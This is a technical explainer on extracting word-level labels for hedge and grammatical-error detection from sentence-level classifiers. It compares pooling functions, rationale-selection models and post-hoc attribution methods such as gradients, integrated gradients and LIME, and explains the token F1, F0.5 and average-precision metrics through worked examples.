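Filter width also matters. When a filter of width five detects an error, all five words in its window count equally as evidence, even if only one of them triggered it. Schmaltz began with 300 filters of widths three, four and five, then switched to 1,000 filters of width one, which made the labels much more precise but found fewer errors. Single-word filters can still detect errors that depend on context because their inputs are vectors from BERT, a transformer similar to RoBERTa, and those vectors already reflect the surrounding words. Schmaltz kept BERT fixed and trained only the layers on top. This may have helped prevent the spreading seen with soft attention, since training on sentence labels couldn't change BERT to encode "this sentence contains an error" in every vector.

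The 1,000 numbers that the filters give a word can also be used to compare it with other words. Schmaltz stores these numbers for all the training words and matches each word in a new sentence to the closest stored one, so that a user can see which training example the model treats as most similar. A stricter version of the labeller marks a word as an error only if the model also marked its closest match as one. Users can reduce false alarms in a new field, such as news, by adding correct sentences from that field to the stored collection, without retraining the model.

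### Why a maximum finds one word and misses others

Learning about words from sentence labels is a case of multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to bags of items, not to individual items. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) defines a bag as positive if any item in it is positive. The same rule links sentence and word labels in the hedging and grammar data, with sentences as the bags and words as the items. Much of the research on this problem concerns sound. For example, a recording might be labeled as containing a dog's bark, and the model has to find when the bark occurs.

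Scoring a bag by its highest-scoring item matches the definition exactly, but it gives a training signal only to that item. Suppose that in "Cells may possibly divide" a model gives "may" 0.6, "possibly" 0.5 and the other words 0.1. The sentence score is 0.6, and training raises it by raising the score of "may". Once "may" reaches 0.95, the sentence is almost perfectly classified and there is little left to correct, but "possibly" has received no training signal from this sentence.

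*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) describes the same defect in sound detection, where only one moment in a recording receives an error signal, so the model can easily miss other occurrences of the sound. In image recognition, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) argues that taking the maximum encourages a network to find one distinctive part of an object, whereas averaging encourages it to find the object's whole extent. The problem is less severe than a single example sentence suggests, because the model can learn about "possibly" from other sentences where it is the only hedge. The model is most likely to miss words that usually appear beside a stronger clue.

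Schmaltz's classifier is less likely to miss one of two relevant words because it takes a separate maximum for each filter instead of one maximum over word scores. "May" can produce the maximum for some filters and "possibly" for others. But two errors of the same kind activate the same filters, and the weaker one may not produce the maximum for any of them.

Fujikawa and Sato also take a maximum for each feature, and their experiments suggest that the features need to be learned first. Taking the maximum directly over a language model's vectors detected wrong answers less well than averaging them in nine of twelve comparisons. When a trained layer first turned the vectors into new features, the maximum did better than the average in all twelve. Schmaltz's method should also work on their network, which has the same basic structure, and would give it the token scores it lacks.

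Other ways of combining the scores spread the training signal more widely, but this can make the word scores less useful. One is noisy-or, which treats each score as an independent chance that the item is positive and computes the chance that at least one is:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ).

With noisy-or pooling, if each of 25 words scores 0.1, the sentence scores 0.93, although no word comes near 0.5. This probably helps explain why Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found that max pooling could locate speech sounds and other sound events while noisy-or failed.

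A better compromise may be linear softmax, a weighted average in which each score is its own weight:

*p* = (*s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ²) / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ).

With scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, this gives 1.32 / 1.8 = 0.73. Raising a score increases *p* only if that score is above half of *p*, here about 0.37. In a positive sentence, training therefore raises both 0.9 and 0.7 and lowers the two scores of 0.1. According to *Power pooling* (2020), this is why linear softmax was the best of the five functions in the 2018 comparison at locating sounds. Soft attention also weights each word by its own score, but it averages the words' vectors instead of the scores.

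### A maximum within marked spans

A maximum is more useful when the labels already narrow down where to look. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use one to detect invented names, dates and citations in text written by language models. They trained the detector on entity-level labels, so this isn't zero-shot sequence labelling. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 42 of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the entities they hadn't changed.

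The detector takes the vectors that the language model computes as it writes, and gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented entity. The simplest way to train it is to give every token its entity's label, but the marked spans are often longer than the actual error. For example, only the "02" in "born in 2002" may be wrong. Suppose the detector gives "born" and "in" 0.1 each, "20" 0.2 and "02" 0.9. A standard loss for an invented entity adds up −log(*p*) over the tokens. The total here is about 6.3, nearly all of it from the three tokens that are arguably correct.

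Obeso and colleagues therefore add a span-maximum loss, which compares only the highest probability in each span with the span's label. For "born in 2002" it charges −log(0.9), or about 0.1. This is the same idea as Rei and Søgaard's maximum loss, applied to a few words instead of a whole sentence. The full loss combines both parts:

*L* = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span-maximum loss.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. Early on, when the highest-scoring token is close to a guess, the token loss gives the detector a signal from every token. The span-maximum loss then lets it concentrate on the most informative token. By the end, tokens outside the marked spans no longer affect the loss, so their scores could drift.

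On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the better of the two detectors scored an invented entity higher than a supported one about 90% of the time. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly, did so 71% of the time. However, the test also takes the highest token score in each entity, so it measures whether the detector finds the right entities, not the right tokens within them. The detector is poorly suited to errors that wrongly connect two real entities, since neither entity is invented.

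### Selecting the words first

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the classifier into two networks, a generator and an encoder. The generator reads the whole text, gives each word a probability of being selected, and then randomly selects words using those probabilities. The encoder predicts the label from only the selected words, which are the model's rationale.

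The two networks train together on labelled texts in which nobody has marked any words. To stop the selector from choosing everything, Lei and colleagues add two penalties:

cost = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words).

The length penalty, λ₁, favours short rationales, and the continuity penalty, λ₂, favours phrases over scattered words. Selecting three neighbouring words in the middle of a text involves two switches, one into the phrase and one out of it, while selecting three separate words involves six. In one experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the total penalty is 7λ₁ for the phrase and 15λ₁ for the separate words.

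The design assumes that a short piece of text is enough to predict the label, not that it contains all the evidence. If a sentence contains both "may" and "possibly", either word is enough to show that the sentence is uncertain, and selecting both adds to the penalty. Like a maximum, the penalty therefore favors stopping after the first strong clue.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had separately rated the beer's appearance, smell and feel in the mouth. The model learned from the ratings alone. For appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that selected about as many words. This test is looser than matching marked words, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct.

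People who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste, and the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. A model trained on all the reviews could therefore predict the rating for appearance from comments about taste, which would make the label a poor guide to which words mattered. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged more.

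#### Training a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) explains why this fails when a network picks the highest-scoring option. Slightly raising the score of one option, such as "may", usually doesn't change the choice, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. Where the choice flips, the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined.

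Lei and colleagues get around this by having the selector draw a few random selections of words from each text. The encoder makes a prediction from each selection, and training makes the selections with lower loss more likely. But a beer review averages 145 words, which allows more than 10⁴³ possible selections, so a few samples give only a noisy estimate of which words helped. Wu describes two other remedies. One keeps the hard choice but calculates the gradient as if the choice were a smooth function. The other replaces the choice with a smooth weighting, as attention does, but then no word is completely hidden.

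This noise makes training unreliable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a version of Lei and colleagues' model five times on sentences from movie reviews, changing only the random starting point. Its F1 for classifying the sentences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The model also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to impose a fixed length on its rationales.

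#### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by never training the selector and classifier together:

1. They train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. They score each word with that classifier's attention or gradients.
3. They keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage.
4. They train a new classifier that sees only what they kept.

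This pipeline, called FRESH, gave much steadier results. On the same movie-review sentences, its best version had an F1 between 0.80 and 0.82, while a classifier that read the full sentences reached 0.90. On whole movie reviews, FRESH kept 30% of the text and had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 using the full text.

The fixed share is a weakness for word labelling because FRESH keeps 20% of a sentence whether it contains three hedges or none. Where human rationales existed, Jain and colleagues also set the share from the rationales' average length, which the strict zero-shot task wouldn't allow.

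The pipeline guarantees that the final classifier used nothing outside the selection. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the first stage chose those words, or how the final classifier used them. To test whether people could use the selections, they also asked crowd workers to guess the verdict of 100 movie reviews from short extracts. The workers were right 99% of the time with passages that annotators had marked, 92% with FRESH's unbroken passages, and 84% with passages chosen at random. Because workers did so well with random passages, being able to predict the label from a passage is weak evidence that an annotator would choose it.

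### When the selection becomes a code

A selector that reads the whole text can work out the label itself and pass it to the classifier through what it selects. Suppose it selects a comma from every favourable movie review and a full stop from every hostile one. A classifier trained alongside it can learn that a comma means "favourable" and a full stop means "hostile". Its predictions would be excellent, and the penalties would be tiny because each rationale is a single mark. The classifier would use only the selected text, but no reader would accept a comma as evidence that a film is good.

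Brinner and Zarrieß call this the "dominant selector" and list it among the known failures of select-then-classify models. The penalties don't prevent it, since a code can be shorter and tidier than real evidence. Interlocking is a related failure that can occur without a code. Early in training, the selector chooses words almost at random, and the classifier may adapt to whatever it gets, such as words about the plot. If the selector then selects "dull", the classifier hasn't learned to use it and predicts badly, so training steers the selector back to words about the plot.

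One response is to add a third network that predicts the label from the words left out, and to penalise the selector during training when this network succeeds. With the comma code, the words left out still include "dull" and "a waste of time", so the third network succeeds easily and the selector has to include those words to avoid the penalty. The penalty also pushes the selector to find all the evidence, not just enough to predict the label. Brinner and Zarrieß consider this only a partial solution to codes, presumably because a selector could include the real evidence and still add a signal of its own.

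FRESH instead removes the incentive by training its first stage without rewarding it for helping the final classifier, so the two can't learn a code together. A code can still arise by accident. For example, if the first classifier's attention falls on different punctuation in positive and negative reviews, the final classifier can learn to use that difference.

Brinner and Zarrieß's 2025 self-training method also tests both the selected words and the remainder, but its classifier never trains on the altered texts, so it can't learn to associate a lone comma with a label. The method fades words out gradually instead of either keeping or dropping each one, so training needs no random sampling. However, training requires extra computation, and the scores take longer to learn than the classification does.

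Brinner and Zarrieß compared the methods by removing the highest-scoring words from movie reviews and measuring how far the probability of the correct verdict fell. Averaged over removals of 5% to 95% of the text, it fell by 0.85 for their method, 0.35 for a model with the third network and 0.21 for a two-network model like that of Lei and colleagues. Removing random words lowered it by 0.24. The two-network model's low figure doesn't prove that it used a code, because reviews often repeat their verdict and its selector may have left plenty of real evidence behind.

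Self-training can also produce misleading scores. The classifier has never learned to handle half-faded texts, so the scores could be fitted to its odd reactions to them. Brinner and Zarrieß accept that adjusting an input to suit a fixed network tends to produce such artefacts, but they argue that training one model to score many texts reduces the problem, because the odd reactions differ from text to text while real evidence recurs. Another of their results supports this. They trained a network to imitate the output of one of their earlier methods, which works out the scores for each text from scratch. The network's scores agreed with the annotators' word labels better than the earlier method's did, although the network had never seen those labels.

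## Computing word scores from an ordinary trained classifier

Often a classifier is already trained and can't be rebuilt around soft attention or a word selector. Post-hoc attribution methods can still compute word scores from it. Most of these methods come from research on explaining predictions, not labelling words, so their scores don't always suit a yes-or-no decision about each word. It helps if words favouring the positive class score above zero, words counting against it score below zero, and a score of zero means the word had no effect.

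| Method | A word's score | Cost per text | Sign | Zero means no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word | one forward and one backward pass | no | no |
| Integrated gradients | gradients accumulated between a blank input and the text | usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | yes | yes, compared with the blank input |
| LIME | the word's weight in a simple model of the classifier | often 5,000 runs of the classifier | yes | yes, if the simple model fits |
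| Attention head | average attention the word receives | almost nothing | no | no |
| Learned mask | how far the word has to stay visible | hundreds of gradient calculations | no | roughly |

### Gradients

Rei and Søgaard tested gradients as an alternative to soft attention. They run the classifier on a sentence to get its prediction *p*, then compute the squared loss as if the correct label were 0, whatever it really is, which gives *p*². One backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to each word's vector *x*ᵢ, and the length of that gradient is the word's score. They reason that a long gradient marks a word that would have to change a lot to make the sentence negative, so the word probably supports the positive label.

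Pretending that the label is 0 matters less than it seems. By the chain rule, the gradient is

*g*ᵢ = 2*p* × ∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ.

The factor 2*p* is the same for every word in the sentence. A target of 1 would replace it with −2(1 − *p*), which gives different lengths but ranks the words the same way. The choice of target therefore doesn't separate words that support the positive class from words that oppose it.

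The lengths also can't be compared between sentences. If *p* comes from a sigmoid applied to a raw value *z*, the gradient equals 2*p*²(1 − *p*) × ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ. The factor 2*p*²(1 − *p*) is 0.29 when *p* is 0.7 but only 0.02 when *p* is 0.99. A hedge can therefore get a much smaller score in a sentence where *p* is close to 1 than in one where the prediction is less certain. Rei and Søgaard note that the lengths vary with the prediction and with sentence length, so they look for words that stand out within their own sentence.

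Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector restores the sign. Suppose the vectors for "may" and "demonstrated" are both the single number 2, and the output's gradient is 3 for "may" and −3 for "demonstrated". Both gradients have length 3, but the products are 6 and −6, so only the products show that the two words have opposite effects on the output.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and how researchers combine them strongly affects how well the scores agree with people. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with human annotations of sentence pairs, movie reviews and tweets. For the transformer, the scores that agreed best with the annotators came from multiplying the gradient by the input and taking the length of the result, which has no sign. Averaging the numbers instead gave agreement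 close to or below that of classifiers with random weights, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences, but averaging divides every word's total by the same number, which can't change the ranking.

#### Adding up gradients along a path

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. A classifier that is already certain about a sentence may be in a similar flat region.

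Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x*′ that contains no information and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, collecting gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here *F* is the classifier's output, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and *i* stands for a single number in the input. A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its vector. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

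In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The scores should add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), and if they don't, the calculation needs more points.

This property gives the scores a sign and a meaningful zero, but not a natural threshold. Suppose a hedge classifier outputs 0.95 for a sentence and 0.05 for the baseline. The word scores add up to 0.9, so three equally important hedges get only 0.3 each. In a factual sentence with the same output as the baseline, the scores add up to zero and can all be close to zero.

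For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every word vector is all zeros. No real word has that vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They also advise checking that the classifier's output for the baseline is near zero. That is plausible for a hedge classifier, because a blank input contains no hedges. It's less clear what a neutral input would be for a grammar classifier, because a row of blanks isn't a grammatical sentence.

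### Hiding words and watching the output

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't use gradients. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed hiding random parts of an input, recording how the prediction changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default version for text:

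1. Choose at random how many of the text's distinct words to remove, then choose which ones.
2. Run the classifier on what remains and record its output.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies with fewer words removed. Each word's coefficient is its score.

Take the three-word sentence "Perhaps it might", and suppose that a classifier gives 0.9 to any version with at least one hedge and 0.1 to any version without one. With so few words, it's possible to list every version:

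| Visible words | Output |
|---|---|
| Perhaps it might | 0.9 |
| Perhaps it | 0.9 |
| Perhaps might | 0.9 |
| it might | 0.9 |
| Perhaps | 0.9 |
| might | 0.9 |
| it | 0.1 |
| none | 0.1 |

If all eight versions count equally, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "Perhaps" this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average without "Perhaps" is as high as 0.5 because two of those four versions still contain "might". "Might" also gets 0.4, and "it" gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

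LIME therefore finds both hedges, whereas hiding one word at a time would find neither, because the output stays at 0.9 when any single word is missing. But each hedge gets only half of the possible range, although either is enough for the label. LIME's extra weight on nearly complete copies would lower both scores further. The linear model also fits badly. Its constant term is 0.3, so it predicts 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 for the full sentence, which isn't a possible probability. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not faithfully describe a classifier that is strongly non-linear near the input.

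In 2021, Bujel and colleagues applied LIME to RoBERTa, replacing hidden words with its mask token and using 5,000 masked versions per sentence. In the sentence about Th17 cells, "may" scored 0.54, but "seems" scored only 0.12, below "to" at 0.15, so no threshold could label all three correctly. In the learner's sentence about "shutel buses", every score rounded to 0.00. This may be the same problem as in the example, because the sentence is still ungrammatical when "shutel" is hidden but "efect" remains. The classifier may also treat a mask token in the middle of a sentence as an error.

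Another drawback of the default version for grammar is that it removes every occurrence of a word at once, so "the" gets one score even if it's correct in one place and wrong in another.

The sign of a word's score can also depend on LIME's bandwidth, which controls how quickly copies of the text lose weight as more words are removed. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the bandwidth for one text, the score for "came" was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. They prove that LIME gives sensible scores for some simple models, such as linear ones, if it uses enough samples. But the number of samples their proof requires grows steeply with the number of distinct words, so long documents are a particular concern.

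#### LIME compared with attention on sentence pairs

*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2019) compared LIME with attention on pairs of sentences. In one pair, the premise is "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and the hypothesis is "The kids are frowning". The classifier, an LSTM with attention, learns only that the second sentence contradicts the first, while human annotators have highlighted the words that explain the label. LIME analysed each sentence separately.

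They also tried adding losses that make the attention less even and apply Rei and Søgaard's minimum and maximum constraints. Another method, Anchors, searches for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when the other words change. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of words that annotators highlighted, which was 18.5% in premises and 35.2% in hypotheses.

| Method | Seconds per pair | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 |
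|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.01 | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| Attention with extra losses | – | 22.2% | 57.8% |
| Anchors | 10 | 27.1% | 58.0% |
| LIME | 64 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Model trained on word labels | 0.02 | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Marking every word | – | 31.2% | 52.1% |

LIME was the most accurate method that didn't train on word labels, and on premises it came within two points of the model that did. Thorne and colleagues describe it as three orders of magnitude (about 1,000 times) slower than attention, but their timings, 64 seconds per pair for LIME and 0.01 for attention, make it 6,400 times slower. At that speed, LIME would take more than a week to process 10,000 pairs on the single processor thread they used.

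The case for LIME is much stronger on premises than on hypotheses. On hypotheses, the extra losses brought attention within four points of LIME, with almost no extra computation when labelling new text. On premises, attention did worse than marking every word, with or without the extra losses. Thorne and colleagues point out that their classifier reads the two sentences independently, although the label depends on how their words relate, so the result partly reflects that design. LIME's advantage also didn't hold for RoBERTa. Bujel and colleagues found that the model's best existing attention head ranked the human-marked words higher than LIME did on all three of their datasets.

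### Reading the attention that is already there

A transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights for how much every token draws on every other token. If *A*ⱼᵢ is the weight that token *j* puts on token *i*, Bujel and colleagues score token *i* by the average attention it receives:

*s*ᵢ = (*A*₁ᵢ + *A*₂ᵢ + … + *A*ₙᵢ) / *n*.

The classifier has already computed these weights, so the scores take almost no extra computation. But it isn't obvious which attention head to take them from, and Bujel and colleagues used word labels to choose theirs.

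Each token's outgoing weights add up to 1 because they come from a softmax. The weights from all *n* tokens therefore total *n*, and dividing by *n* makes the scores add up to 1 in every sentence, whether or not it contains a hedge. The two real hedges in the Th17 sentence scored 0.37 ("seems") and 0.17 ("may"), less than the 0.67 for "shown" in the factual sentence about allergic diseases, so any threshold low enough to mark them also marks "shown".

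A fixed total doesn't force one word to stand out, since each of 25 tokens could receive 0.04. But trained transformers often put the surplus on a few tokens, known as attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the fixed total. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests the idea on small models whose task depends on a trigger token. At positions other than the trigger, a softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token. A model whose attention weights didn't have to add up to 1 did the task about as well and put almost none there. These experiments support the general explanation, but they don't explain why "shown", an ordinary word in the middle of the sentence, stood out in RoBERTa.

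Attention weights also don't show how the rest of the model uses a word's vector. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the gradient and LIME scores for a single-layer transformer. Both scores depend on the attention a word receives and on what the final layer does with its vector. If the final layer cancels that vector, the word has no influence on the prediction, however much attention it got. If the final layer turns the vector into evidence against the class, the attention weight is still positive. In one of their examples, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, while the gradient methods and LIME did not. Their exact results don't extend to deeper models, but those have more steps between an attention weight and the final decision.

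### Learning which words to hide

LIME hides words at random. A more direct approach is to search for the words that matter. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do this with a method called MaRC, which preceded their self-training model. MaRC gives each word a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and uses the values to blend the text with an uninformative input *b*:

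visible text = λ*x* + (1 − λ)*b*

remainder = (1 − λ)*x* + λ*b*.

For *b* they use padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, since the classifier has learned to ignore them. The classifier itself stays fixed. An optimiser adjusts the mask for one text at a time to reduce

−log *p*(visible text) + log *p*(remainder) + size penalty − width reward,

where *p* is the probability of the class that the mask should explain. The first term keeps enough evidence visible to support the class. The second removes evidence from the remainder, which discourages the mask from stopping after one strong clue. The size penalty favours hiding as much as possible. The width reward favours unbroken passages, using the same formula for spreading a word's influence to its neighbours as the self-training model.

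Fitting an input to a fixed network can produce artefacts, as with the self-training method, so Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise at every step and set 5% of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random. The search makes hundreds of passes through the classifier, which takes two to three minutes for some reviews with BERT.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on movie reviews with more extensive annotations, in which 31.4% of the words count as evidence. MaRC's token F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.425 to 0.436 for gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and other post-hoc methods. It was also best at ranking the marked words and better at recovering whole passages.

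None of the methods beat the F1 of about 2 × 0.314 / 1.314 = 0.478 that marking every word would score. MaRC's lead in ranking is a better sign that it finds evidence, but that lead depends on its preference for passages. Mean average precision, which measures how high the words the annotators marked rank, was 0.469 for MaRC and 0.448 for hiding five tokens at a time. Without the width reward, MaRC fell to 0.425. Its advantage therefore comes partly from marking passages, as these annotators did, and might disappear on single-word hedges.

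The comparison also put LIME at a disadvantage because it used only 50 LIME samples per text, far too few to estimate a separate effect for each of several hundred words.

### Counting words in positive sentences

Rei and Søgaard also built a baseline that uses no neural network. It counts n-grams, which are runs of one, two or three neighbouring words here, with special markers for the start and end of a sentence. For each n-gram *k*, it computes the share of its occurrences that are in positive sentences:

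*r*ₖ = occurrences in positive sentences / occurrences in all sentences.

A word's score is the geometric mean of *r*ₖ over all the n-grams that contain it. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to six n-grams: the word itself, two pairs and three triples. If "may" occurs 200 times in the training data, 180 of them in uncertain sentences, *r*ₖ for the word alone is 0.9. The other five n-grams add some context, but if one of them occurred only once, in a factual sentence, its *r*ₖ is 0, which makes the whole score 0 unless the program adjusts for rare n-grams.

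Rei and Søgaard first tried a Naive Bayes classifier, which also works from word counts. They trained it on full sentences and applied it to a small window around each word. The results were unreliable because such a short window contains a very different mix of features from a full sentence.

The frequency scores lie between 0 and 1. A word unrelated to the label scores close to the share of positive sentences in the data, so that share is the neutral point, not 0.5. It is well below 0.5 for hedges, but about two thirds of the FCE test sentences contain an error. If the training sentences are similar, even a correctly used "the" would score above 0.5.

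The baseline can't use distant context, but it can memorise hedges and common misspellings. Any method that extracts word scores from a classifier should be compared with it, because if the method ranks words no better than these counts, there is no evidence that running the classifier helps. On the hedging data, the baseline did better than gradient scores, with a mean average precision of 82% against 78% and 80% for two versions of the LSTM. Bujel and colleagues left the baseline out of their 2021 comparison, but on the same test sentences LIME reached only 78% and the best attention head 80%.

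## Computing token F1 and mean average precision

Rei and Søgaard (2018) and Bujel et al. (2021) both reported token F1, which depends on the threshold, and mean average precision (MAP), which depends only on how the words rank. A method can do well on one metric and badly on the other. Both metrics also depend on details that researchers don't always report, such as how they treat tied scores.

### Merging fragments into words

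Rei and Søgaard's LSTM gives each word one score, so there are no subword scores to merge. The data files for their code, Marek Rei's *Multi-Level Tagger*, have one word and its label on each line. With a transformer, taking the maximum of a word's subword scores, as Bujel and colleagues do, can produce different labels from taking the average, as Schmaltz does.

Suppose a transformer splits the misspelling "shutel" into "sh", "ute" and "l", with scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The maximum is 0.8 and the average is 0.4, so at a threshold of 0.5 the word counts as an error only with the maximum. If a correct word in the same sentence scores 0.6, "shutel" ranks above it with the maximum but below it with the average.

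Taking the maximum favours words with many fragments. If every fragment's score were a random number between 0 and 1, a word with one fragment would score above 0.5 half the time. A word with three fragments would do so seven times out of eight with the maximum, but half the time with the average. This bias may help on the grammar data, since misspellings are errors and tend to split into more fragments. It probably hurts on the biology papers, because long technical terms also split but are rarely hedges. Averaging can instead give a word a low score despite one decisive fragment, if the other fragments score low.

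Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, takes the maximum of a word's fragment scores and argues that this makes the evaluation independent of how each method splits words. This puts every method's scores on the same set of words, but a word's score can still depend on how many fragments it has, so comparisons between classifiers that split text differently can be unfair.

Copying each word's label to its fragments and scoring the fragments would avoid merging, but then missing "shutel" would count as three errors, while missing a short word would count as one.

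### Precision, recall and F1

After thresholding, every word falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are words that both the method and the annotators marked. False positives (FP) are words that only the method marked, and false negatives (FN) are words that only the annotators marked. The fourth group, words that neither marked, doesn't enter the calculation:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

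recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the sentence about Th17 cells, only "may" and "seems" are cues. Marking all 36 words and punctuation marks as cues gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/36, or 0.06. Their ordinary average is 0.53, but F1 is only 0.11.

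F0.5 is a variant that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall) = 1.25TP / (1.25TP + FP + 0.25FN).

In the second form, a false positive adds four times as much to the denominator as a false negative. Researchers often use F0.5 to evaluate grammatical error detection because they consider telling learners that a correct word is wrong more harmful than missing an error. Rei's program for supervised word labelling, *Sequence labeler* (2018), uses F0.5 on the development set to choose the best version of an error-detection model. For zero-shot labelling, Rei and Søgaard chose F1 because they wanted to measure the accuracy of the labels, not their usefulness to learners. In 2023, Bujel and colleagues reported both F1 and F0.5.

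Rei and Søgaard's hedging scores also aren't comparable with those from the original CoNLL 2010 competition. The official scoring program required systems to find each cue's scope (the part of the sentence the hedge applies to) as well, and zero-shot labels don't include scopes.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP) starts by sorting a sentence's words from the highest score to the lowest. At each positive word, it takes the precision of the list down to that point, then averages these values. If the sentence has *k* positive words and the *j*-th of them is in place *r*ⱼ, then

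AP = (1/*r*₁ + 2/*r*₂ + … + *k*/*r*ₖ) / *k*.

In the Th17 sentence, LIME ranks "may" first, "to" second and "seems" third. Precision at the two positive words is 1/1 for "may" and 2/3 for "seems", so AP is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. AP reaches 1 only if every positive word ranks above every negative one. MAP is the average of AP over many sentences.

The table applies all these metrics to the scores that Bujel and colleagues published for this sentence, with their thresholds.

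| Method | Threshold | Words marked | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted soft attention | 0.5 | may, seems, not | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Attention head | 0.32 | seems | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.20 | may | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Soft attention | 0.5 | all except the full stop | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | depends on ties |

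Weighted soft attention has the best F1, but the attention head and LIME have a better F0.5 because they mark no wrong words. The attention head has a higher AP than LIME, although their F1 is the same. The head ranks "may" second with a score of 0.17, so a lower threshold would find both cues and nothing else, while no threshold does that for LIME.

This is why Rei and Søgaard report MAP, which they consider fairer to a method that would improve with a different threshold. However, a user who needs labels has to pick a threshold, and AP can't be used to choose it. Weighted soft attention gets a perfect AP here although it gives "not" a score of 0.94, and its AP would still be perfect if every score in the sentence were a hundred times smaller.

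### Tied scores

Soft attention gives both cues and 33 other words the same published score, 0.99. The published scores have only two decimals, so the model's exact scores may differ slightly. If the exact scores are equal, AP depends on how the scoring program handles ties. Putting the cues first gives an AP of 1, while putting them last, in places 34 and 35, gives 0.04. Random orders average 0.14. Some programs treat tied words as a single group, so both cues get the precision of the whole group, 2/35, and AP is 0.06.

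A method that gives the cues and the other words the same score shouldn't get an AP of 1, so the last two options are the sensible ones. Mihaila uses a different rule when choosing a fixed number of words, and breaks ties by taking the earlier word in the sentence. This makes the result reproducible, but it also makes it depend on where the positive words are in the sentence.

Ties also occur when a model hasn't failed. LIME's default version gives every occurrence of a repeated word the same score. A select-then-classify model that only keeps or drops words assigns only two possible scores, so its AP depends almost entirely on the rule for ties.

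### Combining sentences

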